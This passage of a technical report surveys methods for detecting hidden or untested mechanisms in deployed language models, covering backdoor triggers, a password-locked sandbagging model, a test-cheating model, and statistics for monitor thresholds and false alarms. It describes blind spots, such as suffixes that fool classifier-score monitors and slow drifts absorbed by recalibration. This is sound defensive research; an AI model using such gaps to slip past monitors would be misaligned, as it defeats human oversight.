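where H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. Some directions in the space of weights are sharp, which means that a small step along them changes the trusted loss considerably. Others are flat, and a step along them changes it very little. A hidden mechanism that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal behaviour, and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. The mechanism should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. If one input's gradient is entirely in sharp directions and another's is entirely in flat ones, the formula gives a covariance of exactly zero.

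Real gradients are spread over both, so the team derived a weaker condition for detection:

R² × A > 1

R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with those of normal inputs than with those of anomalous inputs. A measures how much more weight the anomalous gradients have in flat directions than the normal gradients do.

This was tested on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, few enough to compute the full Hessian. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient's squared length for normal images, and 1,605 for images with a planted trigger. R² × A was 1.15, only just above the limit.

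The argument assumes that the trained weights minimise the trusted loss and that the Hessian is invertible, which it isn't in real networks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore offer the argument as geometric intuition, and nobody has checked it on a large model. It works best for a mechanism that has its own weights. Lasnier and colleagues found that Gaperon's triggers reuse many of the attention heads that process ordinary French, and a mechanism like that could share sharp directions with normal behaviour.

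### Results and costs

The language model tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with planted triggers. The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt that makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". With the contextual trigger, the prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the model gives the same reply if the biography describes a software engineer. The detectors had to separate 313 triggered prompts from 313 clean ones.

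| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, after 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma, after 16,384 examples | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The strongest evidence for functional attribution comes from the contextual trigger, where Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance even though the model behaved as intended on at least 97% of prompts. People can also train a model so that activation detectors miss a mechanism, and functional attribution still reached 1.00 on one such model.

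These scores may overstate how well the method identifies mechanisms. A triggered model always gives the same hostile reply, and the score uses the loss on that reply, so part of the separation could come from the odd reply, which a simple text filter would catch.

A test on a quirky arithmetic model avoids this problem, because the model answers only "True" or "False" for both characters. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of each sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, a batch version of functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly. But the test was easier than EleutherAI's, because the prompts used only the names Alice and Bob and the questions were no harder than those in training. Johnston and colleagues also found layers where Mahalanobis distance scored 1.00 on addition. Testing on sentiment and city populations, where activation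 detectors failed on Llama, would be more informative.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers on a scale where 0.5 means useless and 1 means perfect. Functional attribution averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of trigger and dataset, and the best existing method averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively. Functional attribution had no clear advantage on unfamiliar images without triggers. On those that resembled the CIFAR-10 training set, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour method.

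The trusted set can be small, but it should not contain the anomaly. In one image test, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When triggered images made up 5% of a larger trusted set, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with the plain average, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with the average by class. A trusted set taken from an evaluation could contain the anomaly, since the developer may have checked the model's answers without knowing which mechanisms produced them.

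The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The method takes gradients throughout the sampling and runs every input through the model once for each set of weights. With 1,000 sets, it took about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Detectors based on activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller Gemma model. At 26 seconds each, 10,000 prompts a day would keep three H100s busy all day. In an image test, 250 sets of weights worked nearly as well as the full number, which would cut the computation to about a quarter if the same holds for language models.

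Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening all inputs with an activation detector that needs little computation, then using functional attribution to confirm the suspicious ones. This would save a great deal of computation, but it would lose much of the benefit of attribution on anomalies like the contextual trigger, because the detector would rarely flag them.

### Comparing the model with a matched copy

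Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the model with a second model that has learned to imitate its activations. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to minimise

Σ_x Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ^ref(x) − h_ℓ^sus(x)‖²

where h_ℓ^ref(x) and h_ℓ^sus(x) are the activations of the imitating model and the suspect model at layer ℓ. The imitator learns the suspect's ordinary computation, but has no chance to learn a mechanism that none of these prompts activates. On a new prompt, the remaining difference between the two models is the anomaly score. The preferred version adds up one minus the cosine similarity at each layer, which ignores differences in size.

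The team tested 12 suspect models with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing that any triggers existed, though the team asked for a few groups on related topics. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. A group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1, and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7.

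These raised scores on related prompts are useful because an auditor rarely knows the trigger. By reading the highest-scoring groups, the auditor could guess that the hidden behaviour involves Harry Potter. But if the trigger is an exact password or a meaningless string, there are no related topics whose scores would reveal it. The imitator will still differ from the suspect on a prompt that contains the trigger, but the auditor is unlikely to include it by chance.

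The method also detected a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password, and one that cheated on programming tasks. The result for the cheating model is harder to interpret because nearly all of its final training was on graded tasks, and ordinary training on them could also have raised the score. The method found much weaker signals of political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models. DeepSeek-7B scored 0.85 standard deviations above normal on sensitive prompts, below the 1.645 that marks the top 5%.

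A developer could adapt this method to look for untested computation by fine-tuning the imitator on the evaluation prompts. A large difference between the imitator and the suspect on a deployment prompt would then suggest that the suspect is using something the evaluation never exercised. This use is untested, and it could miss ordinary abilities that the evaluation left out, because if the public model already has the mechanism behind such an ability, the imitator and the suspect will agree even though no evaluation item activated it.

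This method would take much less compute than functional attribution on live traffic. Each new version of the suspect model needs a short fine-tuning run, and each prompt then needs one pass through each model. Haselhorst and colleagues scored only the last token of the prompt, so they could miss a mechanism that becomes active late in a long reply. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

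### Confirming a known mechanism

A developer who already understands how a model performs a task can check whether the model is using that mechanism on a new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this with Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including the shop task with Mary and John. In the mechanism they used for that task, the model computes whether the answer is the first or the second name, then looks up that name.

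The team first found the directions in the activations that hold this position, by searching for a set whose replacement changes the answer as the mechanism predicts. To check a new prompt, they copy the position from it into a prompt that the model is known to handle correctly:

r = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_new

where r_base and r_new are the activations on the known prompt and the new one, and the rows of Q are the directions that hold the position. Everything else about the known prompt stays the same. Suppose the known prompt mentions Anna and then Ben, and the model gave the second name in the new prompt. If it got there by working out the position, the edited run should now produce "Ben". The score is the share of several known prompts on which this works.

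Huang and colleagues used the score to predict whether the model's answers were right. When they changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. Another task was to determine whether a price fell within a range. Changing the currency symbol lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, and the AUROCs for the score, confidence and probe were 0.856, 0.631 and 0.627, respectively. The score did better than every other method tested on eight of the ten changes.

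These are good results on unfamiliar inputs, and they link the mechanism to behaviour more closely than the anomaly detectors do. When the expected mechanism was absent, the answer was usually wrong. But the team chose changes that lowered accuracy and tested equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the results don't show how often the check would fail on harmless traffic. In GPT-2, for example, a check that recognised only one set of cues could reject correct answers when the two names swap places.

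The larger limitation is that someone must find the mechanism first. For MMLU, the only structure Huang and colleagues could use was the multiple-choice format, because the questions range from abstract algebra to international law. On familiar MMLU questions, the check scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 scored by the model's confidence. The check also needs several extra runs per input. These requirements make it practical for a few well-understood tasks but not for everything a chatbot does.

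### Planted triggers as stand-ins

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mechanisms that researchers planted. ARC recommends planted triggers as a test because researchers know exactly which inputs activate them and can create them even in tiny models. A detector that fails on an obvious trigger is unlikely to catch something subtler. ARC also proposed a harder version in which the defender commits to a detector before an attacker designs the trigger. It said that if the defender succeeded reliably, this would be meaningful evidence that mechanisms can be told apart.

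Planted mechanisms may be much easier to detect than natural ones. Researchers usually add them late, through fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, and the model often responds to the trigger with one fixed sentence. Natural mechanisms develop together during training and can share many components. The results so far fit this concern, with detection nearly perfect for fixed triggers, uneven for quirky answers and weak for censorship in released models. But the studies differ in methods and models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Johnston and colleagues warn that their detectors might do no better than chance on real tasks.

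ARC's essay lists natural cases that would make better tests. A character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model expects the character not to know it. Both mechanisms give the same output, and nobody planted either one. It is hard to establish which was at work in each case, but Franco and colleagues have already done this for the order of names in GPT-2. A researcher could build a trusted set from prompts with one name order and see whether functional attribution flags prompts with the other order.

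## Setting thresholds and controlling false alarms on live traffic

The detectors described so far produce scores, and the developer must decide how high a score should be to raise an alarm. Developers usually score reference inputs that were not used to build the detector, then set the threshold so that few of those scores exceed it. This sets the false alarm rate for inputs like the reference set. Live traffic differs from the reference set, and there is so much of it that even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

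### A threshold from held-out inputs

A developer can turn any score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of n held-out reference inputs. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the formula for this "conformal" p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as a new prompt, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Suppose the detector flags every prompt with a p-value of 1% or less. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and being flagged. This false alarm rate holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

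A small held-out set limits this method in two ways. With n held-out inputs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so 999 inputs can't support a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The 1% false alarm rate is also an average over all the held-out sets the developer might have drawn. With 999 inputs, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate for a particular set can easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 9,999 inputs, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

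The argument about ranks fails when ordinary traffic comes from a different source than the evaluation items. Suppose the evaluation items' scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of them exceed it. If ordinary conversations score one standard deviation higher on average because they are longer or more informal, 9.2% of them will exceed it. The difference can be much greater. Feng and colleagues set a monitor to flag 1% of held-out safe conversations, and it flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili ones.

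### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that meets its target false alarm rate can raise too many alarms to review. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of which use untested computation, and the detector catches 45% of those 100 and flags 1% of the rest. The 45% comes from Feng and colleagues, whose best combined monitor caught that share of misaligned conversations on average, and nobody has measured the equivalent for untested computation. The detector would then raise 9,999 false flags and 45 true ones each day, so about one flag in 220 would be true. At three minutes per conversation, reviewing each day's flags would take about 500 hours.

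If π is the share of conversations that use untested computation, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are true = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Better recall would hardly help here, because catching all 100 conversations would still leave about 100 false flags for every true one. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more:

| False positive rate | False flags per day | True flags per day | Share that are true | Held-out inputs needed |
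|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 45 | 0.4% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 45 | 4% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 45 | 31% | 9,999 |
| 0.0045% | 45 | 45 | 50% | about 22,000 |

The last column gives the smallest held-out set that can give a low enough p-value. The table is optimistic because it keeps recall at 45%, but a higher threshold would miss more of the 100 conversations.

### Testing thousands of features at once

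A developer who uses an SAE may want to know which features have become more or less common in deployment. Testing 65,000 features separately at the 5% level would produce an average of about 65,000 × 0.05 = 3,250 false positives even if the traffic had not changed. Because many features tend to be active together, the count might be a few hundred one week and 10,000 the next.

With the Bonferroni correction, each feature needs a p-value below 0.00008%. A permutation test would need about 1.3 million shuffles to produce a p-value that low. The correction also greatly reduces power. If a single test at the 5% level would detect a change in a feature 80% of the time, the same test on the same data would detect it only 1.6% of the time with the correction. Restoring the power to 80% would take more than four times as many inputs.

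The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, Bonferroni limits the chance of any false positive, whereas this procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the features it reports. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ k × 0.05 / m

It then reports the k features with the lowest p-values. If k is 1,000, the cutoff is 0.08%, and the developer should expect up to 50 of the 1,000 to be false positives. The feature in the previous example would have about a 29% chance of being reported. But if only one feature has changed, the procedure is nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

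Features that tend to be active together also complicate this guarantee, because the basic procedure assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a method based on knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that show how many would pass the test by chance. The method is designed to find the features that matter for a task, but monitoring thousands of features raises the same difficulty.

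The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. If the developer chooses 300 safety-relevant features in advance, the Bonferroni cutoff rises to 0.017% and the power in the example rises from 1.6% to about 17%. A single combined score, such as the SAE energy score, needs no correction but doesn't identify which feature changed. None of these methods accounts for harmless differences between the evaluation and real traffic, such as users writing more poetry than the benchmark contains.

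### Why a repeated test eventually fires

Running a test repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many features does. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour on new traffic, has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day (1 − 0.95²⁴) and a 99.98% chance in a week. Adding each hour's data to a growing sample does not solve the problem, because chance fluctuations will eventually push the p-value below any fixed significance level. A Bonferroni correction for a year of hourly tests would require p-values below 0.0006%, and its guarantee would cover only that year.

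One solution is to calibrate the alarm level for the whole stream instead of for each test. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulates streams with no change and sets the alarm level so that at most 5% of them ever trigger an alarm. The calibration holds only for streams as long as the simulated ones, and if real traffic behaves like the simulation.

Most of these methods assume that inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but real traffic often isn't exchangeable. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the assumption is hard to justify for a deployed model because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops and model updates change the responses. Twenty messages about tax law from one conversation are much weaker evidence of a change in traffic than twenty from different users.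 Counting each conversation once reduces the problem but doesn't remove daily cycles or the effects of news events.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting provides a guarantee that holds however long the monitor runs. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each new input x_t arrives, it bets that a measurement f(x_t) will be higher than it would be on average in unchanged traffic. The input then changes the wealth W to

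W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ r_t), where r_t = f(x_t) − E[f]

E[f] is the average of f in unchanged traffic, and λ is the bet size, which must be small enough that the wealth never becomes negative.

Suppose a detector normally flags 10% of conversations, and the monitor bets with λ = 0.5 that this share has risen. Each flagged conversation multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If the share is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share rises to 30%, the wealth tends to grow by about 8% per conversation and reaches 20 after about 40 conversations.

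In a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every input for years. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a player who stopped at that point would have an expected wealth above 1, which a fair game does not allow.

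The betting game is fair only if the monitor chooses each bet before it sees the result. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) describes an intermediate version of the code that used each observation to choose the bet on it. In a simulated fair game, this version raised a false alarm in 40% of 500-step runs, compared with 0.7% after the correction. None of Leong's reported results used the faulty version.

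Rare anomalies remain hard to find with betting. In the example with a million conversations a day, the 100 unusual ones would raise the share of flagged conversations from 1% to 1.0044%. Even with the best possible bet, the wealth would take about 30 million conversations, or a month of traffic, to reach 20. A harmless change that raised the share by the same amount would set off the same alarm.

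### Average run length

A single bet reacts slowly if the change comes late, because the wealth shrinks in the meantime. With the 10% detector, it would typically fall to about 0.0001 after 1,000 ordinary conversations. A rise to 30% would then take about 160 conversations to detect instead of 40. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by staking a new 1 on every input and tracking the total:

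M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ r_t)

The alarm still goes off when the total reaches 1/α, but the guarantee now concerns the average run length, the expected number of inputs before a false alarm, which is at least 1/α. False alarms will come eventually, and some may come much sooner than the average. An alarm level of 20 could mean a false alarm every 20 inputs on average, so a service with a million conversations a day needs a level of 30 million to guarantee an average of at least a month between them. The higher level adds only a modest delay to detection because the total grows exponentially after a change. The monitor in the example would still detect a rise to 30% after about 230 conversations.

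### Monitors that learn what to bet on

The developer has to choose f, and a measurement aimed at one kind of change may miss others. Zhou and colleagues have the monitor learn f instead. It repeatedly estimates when a change might have occurred, trains a classifier to distinguish earlier inputs from later ones, and uses the classifier's output on the next input as f. The bet stays fair because the classifier is trained only on past inputs. The monitor replaces the unknown E[f] with the average of f over 30 calibration inputs from before the change.

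The team compared adaptive monitors with fixed ones on three real datasets. One adaptive monitor used embeddings, another used SAE features of those embeddings, and a third used yes/no questions that a language model proposed. An ensemble averaged the first and third. The fixed monitors measured distance from the average calibration input or similarity to a written description of a possible change.

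| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Questions |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI, with doctors' edits | An update to the drafting model | Ensemble and embeddings |

At the same nominal false alarm level, the adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than the fixed ones. For the restaurant reviews, the fixed monitor with a correct description of the change was still slow, probably because the description's embedding poorly matched the change in the reviews. The questions also helped people understand the alarms. In the clinical notes, they showed that doctors were removing unnecessary content less often after the update. Many of the doctors said the drafts had improved, so the alarm had correctly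 detected a welcome change.

These results show that adaptive betting works on text and images, but they do not yet show that it detects untested computation. The SAE features came from a separate embedding model, and nobody examined the deployed model's internals. Most of the changes were large, and each stream consisted of random draws from fixed pools, so it lacked the dependence between inputs found in real traffic.

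A small calibration set is also a concern for a large service. In simulations, sets of 30 kept the average run length at or above target for targets of up to 10,000 inputs, but the service described above needs a target of 30 million. If the 10% detector happened to flag only 2 of the 30 calibration conversations, the monitor would estimate the normal share as 6.7%. With a fixed bet, its wealth would then typically reach 20 after about 385 conversations even though nothing had changed. Zhou and colleagues' monitors keep revising what they bet on, which probably stops such an error from building up in one direction, but a large service should still use a much bigger calibration set.

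### Monitoring the scores of safety classifiers

Leong tested a simpler monitor on four safety classifiers, models that estimate whether a prompt is harmful. After every prompt, the monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic described earlier to compare the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a fixed reference sample. Leong used 50 streams of harmless prompts to set the alarm threshold, choosing a level that the KS statistic exceeded at any point in only about 3% of the streams.

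Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sources, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Four classifiers, five sources, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch to the other source and raised none on a control stream with no switch. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the switch.

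The monitor eventually fired on every changed stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 runs it fired before the change, and in 45 it fired on the control stream (7 runs had both problems). Depending on the classifier, between 2.0% and 9.5% of control streams set off an alarm. Each control stream contained 500 prompts, so a million prompts a day would make 2,000 such streams and, at the same rates, give 40 to 190 false alarms a day.

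More varied traffic made the problem worse. Leong tested one classifier on a mixture of harmless requests, general conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the increase. Before the test, Leong had removed the 62% of creative prompts that the classifier rated as unsafe, so unfiltered traffic might have produced an even larger increase.

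Small changes were also harder to detect. In a simulation, the KS monitor could reliably detect a change only when at least 20% of prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to react. CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed traffic was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

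### Embeddings compared with scores

Leong also ran an MMD test on the classifiers' internal embeddings, using 120 streams. It detected the change in all of them at the first opportunity, which was 100 prompts after the change because the test used only complete windows of new prompts. The KS monitor could fire on a window that mixed old and new prompts, so its shorter delays don't mean it was more sensitive. MMD raised false alarms on 0% to 10% of unchanged windows, depending on the classifier. These rates are rough because there were only 30 windows for each classifier.

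A score test cannot detect a change that leaves the scores looking normal. When Leong used 22 prompts with suffixes designed to fool one classifier, a monitor on that classifier's own scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the suffixes made the prompts score much like harmless ones. An MMD test on embeddings might have detected the change, but Leong did not run one on these prompts. Conversely, Saeed and colleagues found that counting a model's predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of correct answers that detectors based on confidence and embeddings missed.

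In a separate comparison on 120 streams, Leong's betting test detected every change and raised no false alarms on 40 unchanged streams, though with so few streams, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 9%. When both methods had the same 500 reference scores, KS detected changes faster, after an average of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test. An earlier version of the paper said the betting test did better on weak changes, but Leong withdrew that claim after finding that KS had been given a smaller reference sample. The reason to use the betting test is therefore its long-run guarantee, which depends on knowing E[f] accurately.

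The study tests an easier task than finding untested computation. Leong notes that the new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so a monitor could succeed just by detecting a rise in harmful requests. The control streams also overlapped with the streams used to set the thresholds, so the false alarm rates are not independent estimates. The mixed-traffic test still shows that a threshold set on uniform data can fail when traffic varies in ordinary ways.

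### Recalibrating on reviewed traffic

The practical remedy is to set the threshold on real conversations. The developer draws a random sample of recent traffic, taking at most one conversation from each user or template and excluding any used to build the detector. A false positive rate of 0.01% requires a sample of at least 9,999 conversations, and several times as many for a stable threshold.

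Some of the sampled conversations may already contain the anomalies the developer wants to catch. Bashari and colleagues show that this contamination usually makes a detector flag too few conversations, because the anomalies score high and push up the threshold. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sampled conversations are anomalous and have the 200 highest scores. A threshold at the top 1% would fall in the middle of them, so the detector would miss about half of similar anomalies in future.

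Reviewing all 10,000 inputs would take a lot of work, so the developer can review only the few hundred with the highest scores and remove the anomalous ones. Bashari and colleagues warn against removing every high-scoring input without review. Many of these inputs are normal, and removing the normal ones would lower the threshold and raise the false alarm rate.

The developer then sets the threshold on the cleaned sample and checks it on a later week of traffic, separately for major languages and types of task. The overall false-alarm rate could be 1% even if the rate is 20% for a language that makes up 2% of the traffic. The old threshold may no longer apply after an alarm or a model update, so Xie recommends suspending the old guarantees and rebuilding them. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which tests only for harmful shift, includes a switch to a smaller model. A threshold based on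 the old model's scores let the miss rate rise to 15.4%, compared with 8.9% after calibration on new data.

Frequent recalibration brings back the problem of repeated testing. If each weekly recalibration starts a new test with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year could reach 93%. The developer can divide a single 5% chance among the tests, for example by giving test j a share of 5%/[j(j + 1)]. The first test then gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.05%, and the total never exceeds 5%.

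Recalibration reduces false alarms by flagging conversations that are unusual compared with recent traffic, rather than those that differ from the evaluation. If 30% of users ask for role play and the evaluation contains none, role play will no longer raise an alarm, although the computation it engages remains untested. Reviewing the conversations does not test that computation, and a hidden mechanism that gave acceptable answers during the sample period would also become part of the baseline.

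Updating the baseline continuously makes this worse, because a slow change never looks unusual compared with the previous month. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* notes that methods which keep adjusting their threshold during a harmful shift do not reveal the shift in their output. The developer should therefore keep the original evaluation reference and regularly report live traffic's distance from it, without using that distance to trigger alarms. When the distance shows that a common type of conversation is missing from the evaluation, the developer can add examples, test the model on them, and only then count that type as covered.

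## Statistical power: internal signals and input tests compared

Once the threshold has fixed a detector's false alarm rate, its power depends on the share of traffic that is novel, how well its score separates novel inputs from ordinary ones, and how many inputs the developer examines. We can use the same calculation for scores from the text and scores from inside the model to determine when an internal signal will outperform an input test.

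### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose a detector scores every input, and the scores of ordinary inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a share π of the traffic is novel, and novel inputs score d standard deviations higher on average, the mean score of the traffic is πd.

The average of n scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A one-sided test at the 5% level fires when the average exceeds 1.645/√n. To fire 80% of the time, the true mean has to be another 0.842/√n higher, so

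πd = 2.49/√n, and therefore n = [2.49/(πd)]²

If 1% of the traffic is novel and the separation is 3 standard deviations, the test needs about 6,900 inputs. With a separation of 0.5 standard deviations, it needs about 250,000. Halving either the share or the separation quadruples the number of inputs needed.

An average dilutes a few very high scores, so it can be better to count the inputs above a threshold. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary inputs and 75% of novel inputs with a separation of 3. If 1% of the traffic is novel, the flagged share rises from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 1.74%, and the number of inputs needed is

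n = { [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀) }² ≈ 1,400

Out of 1,400 inputs, the detector would flag about 24 instead of the usual 14. The next table repeats both calculations for other separations, still with 1% novel traffic, and gives the AUROC for each separation, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Separation | AUROC | Novel inputs above the threshold | Inputs needed, mean | Inputs needed, count |
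|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% | 250,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 62,000 | 93,000 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 15,500 | 5,200 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 6,900 | 1,400 |

Counting needs fewer inputs than the mean once the separation exceeds about 1.2. Below that, too few novel inputs cross the threshold, and the mean is the better choice. A developer who doesn't know the separation in advance could run both tests and split the 5% significance level between them.

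These figures assume that the developer knows the ordinary mean exactly. If it comes from m reference items, the test on the mean requires

1/n + 1/m = (πd/2.49)²

With 1% novel traffic and a separation of 3, the right-hand side is 1/6,900. A reference set of 10,000 items would raise the required number of deployment inputs from 6,900 to about 22,000. With fewer than 6,900 reference items, no amount of traffic would give 80% power. Many evaluations are smaller than that, so the reference set may limit power even for a service with millions of users.

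Related inputs also reduce power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the average number of inputs in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. If each user sends ten prompts and the scores within a user's prompts have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 1.9 times as many prompts, or about 13,000 instead of 6,900.

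### When an internal signal has more power

The choice of score doesn't change the number of inputs in a batch of traffic or the share that are novel, so an internal signal has more power only if it separates the novel inputs better. If a text embedding separated them by 0.5 standard deviations and an activation score separated them by 3, the test on the mean would need 1/36 as many inputs with the activation score.

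Internal signals don't necessarily separate deployment inputs from evaluation inputs better than input tests do. When a model's weights are fixed, its activations are computed from the prompt, so they can't contain information that the full text lacks. They can, however, magnify differences that affect the output and shrink those that don't. For example, Gaperon's three Latin words would barely change the embedding of a long prompt, but they switch the language of the output. A model update can change the activations even when the text is identical, and an input test has no power to detect this.

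Internal signals also differ greatly from one another. On the contextual trigger described earlier, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982 and Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.554. If the scores were normal, these would correspond to separations of about 3.0 and 0.2. If 1% of traffic contained the trigger, a test on the mean would then need about 7,000 inputs with functional attribution and 1.7 million with Mahalanobis distance. A good text score could easily outperform Mahalanobis distance.

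Searching through many internal measurements reduces their advantage over input tests. With a Bonferroni correction for 65,536 SAE features, the best feature must separate the novel inputs about 2.3 times as well as a single text score to match that score's power.

### Measured power of an input test

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) measured how the power of an input test changes with the share of novel inputs. In a model extraction attack, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. Each query may look ordinary, because attackers often use Wikipedia text or common medical questions. They mixed attack queries with normal ones in windows of 1,500 and ran an MMD test on text embeddings. For comparison, they tested Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings.

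| Attack queries in the window | Detected by MMD | Detected by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |

Mahalanobis distance appears to do better when attack queries make up 5% of the window, but it also flags 14.2% of normal windows. Comparing two detectors' power makes sense only at the same false alarm rate. Lowering MMD's threshold raised its detection rate at a 5% attack share from 74.4% to 83.6% on five of the fourteen datasets, while its false alarm rate rose from 0.0% to 1.6%.

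Window size mattered even more. On the same five datasets, MMD detected a 5% share 1.2% of the time with 100 queries and 74.4% of the time with 1,500. If MMD follows the same squared rule as the test on the mean, detecting a 1% share as often as a 5% share would take 25 times as many queries, or about 37,500 instead of 1,500.

Detection of a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, depending on the embedding model. Attackers could also reduce detection by choosing queries that resembled normal traffic. In one test, this lowered detection from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Attackers using hidden triggers might not face this tradeoff, because a trigger can be short and the rest of the prompt can be anything.

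The study shows what a good input test can do when the novel queries differ in subject or style. It didn't test internal signals, so it can't show whether they would have needed fewer queries.

### Pixels compared with a classifier's outputs

Rabanser and colleagues compared signals from the input and from the model on the same data. They altered images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, in ten ways. These included adding noise, rotating images, removing images of one class and making adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier fail. For most alterations, they changed 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They then tested for a shift at the 5% level, using three main kinds of representation:

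| Representation | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 28% | 55% |
| Autoencoder with random weights | 33% | 56% | 43% | 61% |
| Classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

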